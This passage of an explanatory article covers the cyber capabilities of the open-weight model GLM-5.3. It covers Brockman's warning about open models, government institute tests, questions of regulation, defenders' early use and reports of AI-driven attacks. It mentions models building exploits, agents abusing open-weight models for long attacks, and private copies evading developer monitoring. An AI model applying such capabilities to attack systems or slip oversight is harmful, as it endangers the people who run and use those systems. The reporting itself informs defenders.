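Brockman published his post on 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement. He wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed models in security work, and that the next open-weight model, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that the post links to GLM-5.3 without naming it.

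OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells security tools, so it gains if companies take the warning seriously. But Brockman says the choice of tool matters less than speed, and he urges organisations to start using AI on their own systems at once. He doesn't ask Z.ai to cancel the release. As an example, he had the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them, though he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own.

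He also expects AI to favour defenders eventually, because it can repair old flaws, write safer code and help prove mathematically that a program is secure. These gains take time to reach users, because a defender has to find the flaw, test a repair and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The months before strong models become freely available are therefore valuable, even if the spread of these abilities is inevitable, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert told his readers.

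DeepLearning.AI suggested in August that people might be more alarmed than the threat warranted, because Kimi K3 had built no complete exploits in the joint American and British test. This reasoning does not apply to GLM-5.3, which built several in the Japanese institute's test.

### Governments and later use

The American and Japanese institutes tested GLM-5.3 without placing restrictions on it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. WIRED described a US system for reviewing leading models around their release, but called the treatment of open models a big remaining question. Such reviews are hard to apply to a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, but that doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models.

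Some defenders began using GLM-5.3 before the weights were public. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested its ability to find bugs in websites, and he expected its low cost to help defensive work. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* carried a report that the model had found a serious vulnerability in Cursor, a popular programming tool. Microsoft's October credit to Yuki Chen is better confirmed, but it names GLM without the version.

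Criminal use is much harder to document. The complex attacks that AsiaOne reported in October took place in Irregular's simulations. Axios mentioned an automated attack on Taiwan's government that, according to researchers at the company Dream, used open-source AI agents. Dream reported this before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* states that agents can now carry out long attacks by abusing open-weight models, a claim about such models in general. If an attacker uses a private copy of GLM-5.3, Z.ai receives no requests that could reveal the attack, and investigators would have to identify the model from whatever the attacker left behind.
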